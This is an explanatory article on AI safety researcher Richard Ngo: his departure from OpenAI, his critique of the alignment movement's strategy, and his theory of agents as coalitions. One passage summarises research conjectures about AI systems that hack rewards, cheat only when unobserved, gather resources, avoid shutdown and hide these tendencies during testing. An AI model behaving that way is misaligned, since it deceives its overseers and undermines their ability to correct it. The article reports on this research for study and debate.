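# Richard Ngo's departure from OpenAI and his later views on AI safety

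## Who Richard Ngo is and why he left OpenAI

Richard Ngo is a researcher and writer who has worked on the risks of advanced AI since 2018, first at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and later at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He resigned from OpenAI in November 2024 and has worked independently since. His departure drew attention partly because he had written some of the standard explanations of why advanced AI might be dangerous, and partly because many of the company's other safety staff had left in the preceding months. He has since criticized OpenAI's leadership and the AI safety movement, including his own conduct.

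Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. OpenAI's stated mission is to build it for everyone's benefit. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Researchers have usually contrasted it with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Ngo worked on alignment during his years at AI companies, but he now doubts that there is a real distinction between the two kinds of research.

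### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. He then worked at DeepMind as a research engineer on the technical AGI safety team. In his essay *What just happened?* (2026), he writes that the team had trouble recruiting because it took the prospect of AGI far more seriously than most of the company did. In 2019 he and his colleagues Jan Leike and Miljan Martic trained virtual characters to follow instructions in ordinary language. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. He describes himself as very unproductive in this period and blames alienation from the work.

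He was more interested in philosophical questions. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast Manifold, that people at DeepMind were more confused than he had expected about what AGI meant and what the arguments for existential risk rested on. He left DeepMind in 2020, before he had an offer from OpenAI, and spent a year on a Cambridge PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, which he says was barely a field. He also designed an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals.

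Ngo moved to OpenAI in 2021. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces him as a researcher on governance and forecasting, while in the interview with Hsu he describes his job as "futurist". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had employed a futurist before and wanted another, so he contacted Ngo on Facebook. The two met fairly regularly, and Ngo had a degree of intellectual freedom that he thinks DeepMind would not have given him because of its attention to academic credentials. Formally, he worked under Miles Brundage, who led the company's policy research and later became its senior adviser on AGI readiness.

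Ngo made his case for AI risk in these years, before the systems he was worried about existed. His 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles* argued in four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals; the goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will therefore end up in control of humanity's future. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) tried to ground the argument in how companies actually trained their models. They began with reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In one early experiment, a simulated claw trained on human ratings to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it had succeeded. A more capable model that understood its own situation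 could choose to cheat only where it expected nobody to notice, and punishing the cheating that people caught would teach it to cheat more subtly. A model could also learn the wrong goal, as when agents that needed keys to open boxes in training went on hoarding keys once there were more keys than boxes. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources, avoid shutdown and hide both tendencies during testing. The paper presented all this as conjecture in need of research. Ngo still thinks the core of the argument is sound, but he told Hsu that it is too abstract to rely on heavily until somebody fills in the detail.

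### The resignation note

Ngo announced his departure on 13 November 2024 in a message on OpenAI's internal Slack, then posted the message publicly. He asked people to read it more literally than most such messages, because he had tried to write only what he straightforwardly believed.

"There was no single main driver of my decision," Ngo wrote, in the text that Data Center Dynamics reproduced. Brundage had left three weeks earlier, and Ngo saw the aftermath as a natural time to leave too. He also wanted to develop his ideas more publicly and with a wider range of people. In the sentence that made headlines, he wrote that he still had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", which had made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term.

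Taken literally, as he asked, this statement describes what he did not know and accuses nobody. But it does imply that he still didn't have the answers after three years inside the company with regular access to its chief executive.

Next in the note, Ngo discussed the company's mission, which he described as making AGI "go well". The "making AGI" half seemed to him well on track, but he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to the other half, especially to preventing existential risks. He gave two reasons, neither specific to OpenAI. Strategy about the distant future is inherently hard, and the scale of the stakes can amplify "biases, rationalizations, and tribalism", including his own.

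The rest of his message was warm. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quoted him as saying he had "really enjoyed" the job "despite all the ups and downs". He planned to do mostly independent research on AI governance and the theory of alignment, and was not immediately looking for other work. He closed by telling his colleagues that he expected the stakes to keep rising and hoped they would meet them with integrity and with clarity about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission".

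### The twelve months before

The period he referred to began, almost to the day, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, with Brundage among the earliest. Altman was back in five days, after pressure from staff and investors (Fortune, 2025). Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit the following April, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that this "sealed the deal" for him.

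In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out within four years how to keep AI safe once it was far more capable than humans. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, left. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then reversed himself, and Leike had worked with Ngo at DeepMind. According to reporting that Obsolete cites, the team never received the 20 percent of computing power that the company had promised it. A day after Leike left, it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose their vested equity, which often made up most of their pay. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and took the story to the news site Vox. Altman responded that the company had never clawed back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that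 it embarrassed him.

The departures continued through the summer. Kokotajlo told Goldman that, of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by late August. He did not think they had coordinated; he said people were "sort of individually giving up". In September the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two research leaders resigned, while the press reported plans to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company. Brundage resigned in October, when his AGI Readiness team ended and its members moved to other groups. Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety, announced her departure the week before Ngo announced his.

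Ngo does not specify in the note which of these events he meant. He mentions Brundage's departure only to explain the timing. The phrase "the last twelve months" covers the fight over Altman, and a reader in November 2024 would naturally have thought of it, but the date is the only basis for inferring that Ngo meant it.

OpenAI maintained publicly during the year that nothing alarming had happened. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman described the September resignations as amicable and uncoordinated, but conceded that it was not natural for one of them to be so abrupt. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial. The company had some basis for this claim. It had set up a new safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor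 who works on AI security, to its board, and some former Superalignment staff had continued similar projects in other teams. None of this was a response to Ngo, whose note made no accusations.

### How people read it

By then, the press was treating such departures as a pattern. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) had reported Brundage's exit three weeks earlier, and Transformer also used "yet another" for Ngo's. Transformer named more than a dozen people who had left before him and called his departure "particularly symbolic", because he was influential in the AI safety community and had worked on the problem since 2018, long before it was fashionable. It also reported that the letter was "not entirely negative". Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI's total headcount had nevertheless grown dramatically over the same period as it expanded its products.

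Researchers wondered what the note left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AGI is likely to kill everyone, replied that he hoped Ngo would one day be free to say everything he believed, rather than only part of it. Others would have found the exodus less worrying. Goldman also reported that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought in 2024 that AGI was decades away and the fear of it overhyped.

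Ngo's farewell note looks restrained compared with Leike's. Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" until they "reached a breaking point" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ngo didn't blame particular people for a particular choice, as Leike did, but reported that he could no longer tell whether he was helping.

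Brundage is the closer comparison, since he too left politely to work independently. He was more specific than Ngo about OpenAI's limits on what he could publish, which had "become too much", he wrote in the post that Obsolete quotes at length. He also made the broader claim that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and that the company had offered to support his future work. He advised those staying to speak up, because doing so would harm them less than they thought. Ngo asked for something similar when he appealed to integrity, but he did not name an obstacle. Rosie Campbell, another close colleague of Brundage who resigned after him, wrote in the same tone as Ngo. Futurism quotes her as saying she was "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year".

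Obsolete suggested that Brundage may have written mildly despite serious worries because public complaints, while putting pressure on OpenAI, also discourage safety-minded people from working there. That matters if you believe OpenAI may build AGI within years and can still change course. This hypothesis also fits Ngo, though his later writing suggests a less flattering explanation for some of his earlier restraint.

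### What he said later

His interview with Hsu, which came out after he published a book of short stories in December 2025, is still fairly gentle. He said Altman has "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode", and is so good at both that people are shocked when he switches between them. Ngo stressed that he was drawing on public events and not hinting at secrets. He also described how staff argued over the non-disparagement agreements. Some defended the terms as reasonably normal for a hedge fund, while others answered that OpenAI was not trying to be one. Ngo leaned towards the second view. He argued that if the head of an AGI company believes he is about to gain an extreme amount of power, he should be compared with generals and political leaders and held to correspondingly higher standards.

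Hsu partly defended Altman. He has known Altman for years, and Altman was an early investor in one of Hsu's companies. Hsu considers him a straight talker and did not think he was directly lying about anything. In Hsu's experience, nobody can run a large organisation without sometimes being Machiavellian, even for wholly altruistic ends. Ngo called that "somewhat true".

By August 2026 he was no longer being diplomatic. *What just happened?* mainly attacks the way alignment researchers helped to speed up AI, but in it he also admits his own part. He writes that the attraction of money, prestige and closeness to power was "a large part of why I joined OpenAI originally", and he suspects that most people who joined earlier cared less about prestige than he did. Once there, he went along with Altman in a way he now calls sycophantic, meaning that he habitually flinched from any thought that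 would put him at odds with powerful people.

His main example concerns an "overhang", meaning unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later cause a sudden jump in AI ability. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing while software lags behind, whoever discovers how to build AGI can run it on all that hardware at once, and the change is abrupt. If the discovery comes earlier, while chips are scarce, further progress has to wait for more chips, and society gets time to adjust. Altman made this argument to Ngo in person in 2022 or 2023, and also in a blog post, as a reason why moving quickly towards AGI would be good for safety. Ngo accepted it. Then he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories. By Altman's own argument, more chips would make an abrupt change more likely. Ngo writes that he only then viscerally took in that Altman "had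 been lying about his motivations", and that the contradiction was greater than anything he had let himself consider.

The episode is good evidence that concern about an overhang wasn't driving Altman's decisions. It is weaker evidence that he was lying when he made the argument, since people change their minds, and a chief executive might want more chips for other reasons while still believing that an overhang is dangerous. Ngo partly concedes the difficulty of proving dishonesty when he tries to explain why so many people have turned against Altman on comparatively little concrete evidence. He argues that Altman projects sincerity so strongly, through what Ngo calls an "earnestness field", that people who catch Altman in even a small falsehood lose trust in him all at once, then struggle to explain why to anyone else. Given that limited evidence, an outsider can reasonably stay undecided.

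The record does not quite show that Ngo already thought all this when he wrote the 2024 note. He does not say when he heard about the factories. The Wall Street Journal reported on the plans in February 2024, so they could well be among his "unanswered questions", but he has not said that they were. The note criticises no individual, and its one admission of fault is that he too was prone to bias and tribalism. The prestige motive, the sycophancy and the word "lying" all come from his 2026 essay, which he wrote to make a case after nearly two years outside the company. Hindsight may have helped him see his motives more clearly, or it may have made them seem simpler than they were.

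When Ngo reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AGI companies, he found that he had given it the strongest downvote the site allowed. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also admits that while he worked there, he was no better at publicly criticising his employer than the colleagues he now faults for their silence.

In the comments under *What just happened?*, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that people get almost no credit for steps they do not take. Someone with better judgement than Ngo might have refused to join OpenAI, he suggested, and would then have struggled to get noticed, whereas Ngo's writing gets part of its attention because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Kulveit doubted that most people could keep turning down status and money without convincing themselves that the tempting choice was harmless. Ngo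 replied that he was not writing for most people. He hoped to influence a few leaders, whose example would make it easier for others to follow.

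## His criticism of the AI safety movement's strategy

Ngo wants to influence leaders in the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, campaigners and donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He began criticising the movement's strategy while still at OpenAI and became much harsher after he left.

### Two early warnings

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), Ngo argued that the AI safety movement tends to act in ways that increase its own power, whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, and prefers to hire and fund people who share its worries. Outsiders cannot easily tell this from ordinary ambition, so they resist it. Ngo thought the movement should put more weight on competence and on legitimacy, for example by informing the public. He cared less whether decision-makers already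 feared AI than whether they would respond sensibly once the danger became obvious.

Readers objected that Ngo had written about power-seeking in AI without mentioning his employer. The objection looks stronger now that he has admitted that he shied away from criticising OpenAI, but it does not refute his argument, because a safety movement can provoke resistance by seeking power even if the companies around it seek more of it.

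In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk he gave in 2024 and published in March 2025, Ngo divided the movement's history into three waves, each with its own ethics, and argued that the third would have to understand political conflict. He used environmentalism as a warning because it had good aims and real political success but had still done harm, for instance by fighting nuclear power.

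While at OpenAI, Ngo wrote a note on whether to pause AI development. In it, he hoped AI safety would be the community that knew most about cutting-edge systems, where the most talented young researchers came to talk about the models. He now regards his past efforts to engage with mainstream machine learning on its own terms as part of "a significant mistake". *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a long reply to his 2026 posts, quotes the passage.

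### How a movement gets the opposite of what it wants

Those posts, including *What just happened?*, form a sequence planned in five parts. Ngo argues in them that the movement has already backfired. Its plan was to advance alignment ahead of capabilities, so that people would know how to control AGI by the time anyone could build it. Instead, he says, alignment researchers became one of the strongest forces pushing capabilities forward and made little progress on alignment. He calls this pessimization, his word for the tendency of people or movements to produce the opposite of their stated goals.

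He traces the trouble to how researchers justified their work. Early theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, chose problems they could not have solved even if making AI safe were far simpler. Under the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, researchers began to defend a project by predicting how much better the world would be with it than without it. Nobody can observe the world without the project, so a person who wants a particular job can nearly always imagine a scenario in which taking it helps.

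Ngo uses the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for cases where someone considers an outcome so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and so becomes a major cause of it. He gives the example of the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI in 2017 in exchange for a board seat. OpenAI's backers had pledged a billion dollars, so the grant looked like 3 percent of the total. But they reportedly donated only $133 million, which made the grant more than a fifth.

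Bad arguments of this kind might not have lasted if people had challenged them. Ngo thinks few did, because people were afraid to criticise the powerful and followed norms that required them to assume good faith. He singles out Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer RLHF and whose writing did the most to move the field towards practical experiments. Christiano had predicted, correctly in Ngo's view, that AI would improve gradually and without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. People took his success as a reason to trust OpenAI, where he worked. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed scaling up language models in discussions within the company, but can find no public criticism from him at the time.

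A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled, in the comments under *What just happened?*, that the company guided researchers to dismiss talk of existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal advocacy. The resistance came mostly from middle managers who did not think AGI was near, which suggests that ignorance played a part as well as fear.

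Ngo argues that, without open criticism, the meaning of "alignment research" broadened. MIRI worked directly on the hard problem. Christiano's experiments at OpenAI aimed to make such work possible later. Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team and now runs its rival Anthropic, built larger models partly to allow experiments like Christiano's. People came to see each new activity as a central example of alignment, though it was further from the original problem. Ngo calls the result "pragmatic alignment", which means accepting arguments from expected consequences as grounds for building AI, without challenging the misuse of those arguments.

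Ngo no longer thinks the terms "alignment research" and "capabilities research" can be salvaged. In an exchange with someone he had once disagreed with, he conceded that the other person had been "significantly closer to the correct position", but thought both of them should have asked whether anyone could clearly distinguish the two kinds of research. He asked how one could be extremely good and the other extremely bad if they are so similar.

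Ngo is confident only that people who pessimize cannot be trusted with great power. He does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, which would require the kind of prediction he distrusts in others. Some commenters found this evasive, since the researchers he criticises had accepted some acceleration as a worthwhile tradeoff, and showing that they judged badly would require estimating the harm it caused. Ngo answered that he was mainly objecting to the rationalisation. He wants the community to treat unverifiable claims about what would otherwise have happened as rationalisation by default, unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity. That rule would catch some self-deception, but it would also penalise honest people whose work depends on such claims.

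### RLHF and ChatGPT

The most important case is ChatGPT. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AIs on tasks too difficult to check directly. RLHF was supposed to be a first step, but Ngo says the next step mostly never came, and RLHF became a technique for building products. OpenAI used it in InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, and in WebGPT, which could search the internet.

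John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on WebGPT, presented the project to colleagues as alignment work. Ngo remembers the argument being that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined. A researcher who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team wrote in the comments that he had argued against this reasoning to everyone involved. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with its question-and-answer format and use of RLHF. Someone on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into the industry.

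Christiano has defended his part in this. *What just happened?* quotes his view that ChatGPT's effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good dialogues. Ngo counters with InstructGPT, where OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than 100 times its size that had learned from examples alone. He finds it suspicious that Christiano left this result out.

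The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the small model had trained on the raters' own preferences and may have overfitted to them. Ngo at first said this did not change his point much, then conceded in the comments that it could bring the advantage "a long way down". He also learned that Yudkowsky, who is not a pragmatist, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF because its researchers measured how far they could push the method before it failed. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that turned out badly. There is good evidence that ChatGPT descended from WebGPT, but it is much less clear whether the researchers were deceiving themselves.

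The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team gave a scientific reason for starting with RLHF rather than debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. If researchers had tried debate first and it had worked, they could not have known whether the debate helped or whether any training on human judgements would have done as well. Ngo replied that asking whether a method works teaches people little, and that he would rather they study what is surprising about it.

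### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's leaders initially paid little attention to language models. They expected AGI to come from agents acting in simulated worlds because they thought words alone would have no connection to reality. Irving, who had come from OpenAI, argued that language already contains the knowledge of people who live in the real world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had doubted that the method would work but concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

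Ngo recalls colleagues justifying this by saying that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. He thinks the argument was insincere, because people who feared reinforcement learning would not then have added it to language models. That conclusion seems hasty, since someone could reasonably prefer a model that learns mostly from human writing, with some reinforcement learning at the end, to one that learns by trial and error from the start. The head of Anthropic's oversight team also thinks language models have been safer than the likely alternatives, partly because people can read much of their reasoning.

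Anthropic's first paper described training an assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ngo objects that the company was building an assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer, and calling that tackling alignment "directly". He sees "helpful" as capabilities research under another name and "harmless" as partly political censorship. He counts three of the six harms in a later Anthropic paper as ideological (social bias, offensive output and extremist texts). His complaint about capabilities research is stronger than the one about censorship, since reasonable people of many political views would want a chatbot not to write extremist texts.

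Ngo also retracted a criticism of Amodei, who led the team behind OpenAI's scaling laws paper. The paper showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power, and Ngo had cited it as work that Amodei was unwilling to hold back. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months, and one reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed releasing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's wishes from Amodei's position as senior author.

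### The overhang argument

Like Altman, Christiano argued that faster progress now would prevent a more abrupt jump later. He applied the idea to RLHF, investment in AI agents and spending on training. Ngo says other people found similar reasons to speed up whichever part of AI they worked on, always assuming that something else would limit progress. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", since the supposed limit is whatever no safety researcher has yet decided to accelerate.

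The supply of chips was the most plausible real limit. But AI has since attracted enough investment to account for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many safety researchers also take seriously the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. Ngo does not expect one, but says that anyone who does can hardly claim that using up spare hardware improved safety.

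One commenter thought Ngo had misread the overhang argument. According to the commenter, everyone agreed that working faster would bring AGI sooner, but the hope was that progress would then be slower during the most dangerous period because fewer chips would exist by then, even if software drove the change. This answers the charge of incoherence, but only if early success does not also lead to chip factories being built sooner, which the commenter conceded impressive AI might do. The head of Anthropic's oversight team, who defends much of the other work Ngo criticises, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

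### Whether better choices were available

Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and long-standing participant in these debates, thinks Ngo is too kind to the movement's founders. MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan. Ngo replied that the plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was to work out a theory of agents, and MIRI would build nothing without one. His reply distinguishes MIRI's conduct from OpenAI's, but does little to support his view of the early movement as a model of clear thinking.

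Another reader suggested that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, particularly when AI was weak, and that warning people about AGI was bound to inspire some of them to race towards it. If so, the movement may not have had a better option. This could explain why capabilities moved faster overall, but not why people who feared AGI took jobs building it. A more sympathetic commenter thought the movement had plausibly done worse than it would have by staying out of AGI companies.

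The head of Anthropic's oversight team thought the dispute depended entirely on whether practical alignment work had made matters worse. He said he would have made many of Christiano's choices himself and would change course if they had done harm. But he could imagine things being worse today, with equally capable AIs that caused havoc whenever they could or reasoned in ways nobody could read. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed this mostly to luck.

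### Anthropic and the concentration of power

Ngo fears that very few people will control AI and, through it, society. He therefore distrusts the idea that good people should build AGI before bad ones do. He credits Anthropic with holding back its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out and with standing up to the Trump administration. But he says Amodei's scaling work at OpenAI helped start the race that Anthropic now says it must win. He also finds it telling that no employee has publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier.

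Some readers think the world is better off with Anthropic than without it. One argued that it has done more safety research than another company in its place would have, and that it would probably support a pause. Ngo considers this reasoning circular, because altruistic people decide that they should have more power and then count gaining it as an improvement to the world. When it is time to pause, they may refuse because they think the world would suffer if they fell behind. He would feel better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment. The head of Anthropic's oversight team partly agrees. He describes the company's leaders as responsive to good arguments, but doubts that helping a favourite developer get ahead is anyone's best way to improve the world.

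Ngo doesn't think government control solves the problem either. Banning the release of powerful models for anyone to download would make it harder for terrorists to design a bioweapon, but it would also leave more power with companies and states, which could misuse AI or lose control of it. Central control may therefore be a better response to the threat of bioweapons than to the threat of an AI takeover. He would counter bioweapons mainly with specific defences against disease, and design the overall strategy around actors who seek power. He has no firm view on whether such a ban would be good.

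He has similar doubts about the Pause movement, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He admires its courage and thinks it could appeal to both the populist right and the socialist left. But he can easily imagine a "Pause AI" law that in practice reserves AI for one party, the military or the president's favourite company. A volunteer with the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group has always asked for international limits on computing power, with verification and enforcement, and is wary of favouring any party or nation. A treaty setting such limits would be harder for one faction to turn to its advantage than a domestic law, if governments agreed to it.

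### Four mistakes that he thinks people are repeating

Ngo lists four current strategies that he expects to go wrong in familiar ways:

- urging Washington to treat AGI as a far more pressing matter;
- doing "alignment research" that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building AIs to automate it;
- trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI;
- giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform, as the field once did with machine learning.

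*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* accepts Ngo's criticism of automated research and of political conformity, but treats government action as one of the few ways to restrain a company like Elon Musk's xAI, which the movement barely influences. It offers no better plan for Anthropic than trusting the company. It also doubts Ngo's hope that the United States and China could simply trust each other not to race, given how far the Soviet-American arms race went before the test ban treaty of 1963.

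Ngo mostly proposes rules for individuals. He says people should choose as if they were choosing for many others like them, which would stop most of them from joining a harmful company to make it slightly better. One reader replied that the same rule leads to the opposite conclusion, because if everyone who worried about AI left the companies, only people who did not worry would build it. Ngo also wants people to state publicly what would change their minds, then either change course or explain why they have not. He argues that if Amodei had openly committed Anthropic to staying behind the frontier, others could have held him to it.

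Finally, Ngo says that doing good sometimes means giving up money, prestige or power. Kulveit objects that restraint earns almost no credit, based on his own experience in Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague. In early 2023 its members discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, and chose not to publish. For several years they struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kulveit thinks most people need incentive-compatible rules, under which each person does best by being honest and following them. Ngo answers that a small community that does reward restraint could achieve more in the long run. He does not say how the community would verify that someone had a dangerous idea and kept quiet.

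*Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (September 2026), a reply post, argues for working with power rather than withdrawing from it. A commenter under *What just happened?* similarly argued that even a flawed regulator affects the world more than better norms in what is essentially an academic community. On this view, the movement should learn from the nuclear industry, finance and epidemiology how to turn warnings about catastrophe into enforceable rules. This is a serious challenge to Ngo, because his advice is much more about whom to trust than about how to pass a law.

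His own incentives have changed too. One commenter observed that contrarian essays now earn him more respect than he had at OpenAI. He also has a grievance against Resolution, an AI safety organisation that by his account withdrew a job offer because of his public political views. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he advised people not to work there, and wrote that his judgement of the episode was strongly influenced by his belief that the community's strategies keep backfiring. Ngo concedes that people should be more sceptical of him and his advice because he is recommending sacrifice after already gaining money and prestige from OpenAI.

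## His theory of agents as coalitions

The job that Resolution withdrew was in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, beliefs and goals are. Ngo dismissed this field during his first five years in AI safety and took it up only around 2024, without a strong mathematical background. In March 2025, four months after leaving OpenAI, he published a sketch of his main project, a theory of intelligent agency. He calls the theory "scale-free", meaning that the same principles should hold for the parts of a mind, people, companies and states. He proposes that an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, and that each subagent consists of smaller ones. He calls this coalitional agency.

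He had raised the idea before, in a post titled *Coalitional agency*. He had been arguing that as AIs became more intelligent, they would make their goals more systematic until they maximized one simple thing that people would find worthless. AIs that protected their existing goals might stop short of that.

### Two theories and what they leave out

Economists usually model a rational agent as an expected utility maximizer, which picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. A 50 percent chance of something worth 10 has an expected utility of 5, so such an agent prefers it to a guaranteed 4. Ngo thinks this model works well for one-off choices from a fixed set of options but badly for agents that learn. The theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, but real agents build both from the same concepts, so both change when the concepts do. Real agents also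 pick up habits by trial and error long before they know why the habits work.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes the brain as a stack of levels, each predicting the activity of the level below, with the lowest predicting sensory input. When a prediction and an observation conflict, the agent can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A goal is a belief so rigid that acting is easier than revising it. Ngo admires the theory for explaining goals and beliefs in the same terms. It also includes expected utility maximization as a special case. If an outcome's utility is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's goals assign to it, the agent maximizes expected utility (leaving aside the value of gathering information).

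Ngo objects that active inference, as far as he understands it, doesn't account for goals bargaining or fighting inside one agent. The biggest obstacle to one goal is often another, so he expects that any goal that can learn will develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts. A theory in which agents are strategic towards each other but purely cooperative within themselves gives one level special treatment, so it isn't scale-free.

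Much of this has precedents. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simpler agents in 1986, and Ngo credits him with the core premise. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit called for a mathematical theory in which a group and its members are the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails his test, because a contract is not an agent. He also wanted the theory to represent goals and beliefs, and to describe conflict between levels, such as a group gaining agency as its members lose it. Kulveit compares the subject's current state to the study of conflict before game theory, when military strategists, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it and few people expected mathematics to help.

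### Dividing ten cakes

The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard account of how utility maximizers merge. He proved that, under assumptions that look reasonable, a group acting as a single utility maximizer must maximize a weighted average of its members' utilities. Ngo tests this on two agents, Alice and Bob, who each value only their own cake.

Suppose there are ten cakes, each worth 1 to whoever gets it. If the merged agent gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4, giving Alice all ten cakes scores 6, giving Bob all ten scores 4, and an even split scores 5. Alice therefore gets all the cakes, as she would with any weight above 0.5. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the merged agent is indifferent between them, and even a tiny bribe could lead it to give all the cakes to either person.

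Tossing a coin for the cakes seems fairer, but the expected utility of a toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so it can never be higher than both. One commenter objected that utility maximizers sometimes like gambles. For example, an agent whose utility is the square of the dollars it gets prefers an even chance of $0 or $2, with an expected utility of 2, to a certain $1, with a utility of 1. Ngo answered that this agent would still rather have the $2 for certain. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, rejects the axiom that forbids strictly preferring the toss to both results. He thinks rational agents should be able to commit themselves to values like fairness by prior agreement.

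The example depends on the tenth cake being worth as much as the first. If Alice and Bob each valued cakes at the square root of the number they got, the equally weighted average would be higher with five each (2.24) than with ten for one of them (1.58). So weighted averages don't rule out sharing in general. Another reader argued that indifference is harmless even when every cake has the same value, since the merged agent can buy cakes for whichever of them has the cheaper ones. Suppose each brings 6 coins, and there is an equal chance that Alice's cakes will cost 1 coin and Bob's 2, or the reverse. Alone, each can expect 4.5 cakes. Together they can spend all 12 coins on the cheaper cakes, so each gets 12 cakes half the time, or 6 on average.

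Ngo agreed, but said that the arrangement fails as soon as the bargaining is less than ideal. Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about what their cakes cost. Whoever finds out that no more cake is coming has a reason to break the deal. An ally of Alice could sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to feeding her. Defenders of the standard theory treat these problems as messy details, whereas Ngo takes them as hints that the theory is missing something fundamental. This is a better argument than the one based on the cakes themselves, because it applies however Alice and Bob value them.

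Another objection was that sensible agents would reject any merger if a different one would make both better off, and that only mergers that produce a utility maximizer pass this test. Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If each spouse controls some decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, and a single dictator who cared about both could in theory do better. But neither spouse would trust the other with that power. The objector suggested that two AIs could solve the trust problem by jointly building a successor, watching each other install its code, and handing over their resources to it. Ngo thought this would work only if the successor's goals were explicit in its code, which is not the case for a neural network. An AI might even strengthen its bargaining position by making itself angrier about losing cake.

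### Markets, auctions and ballots

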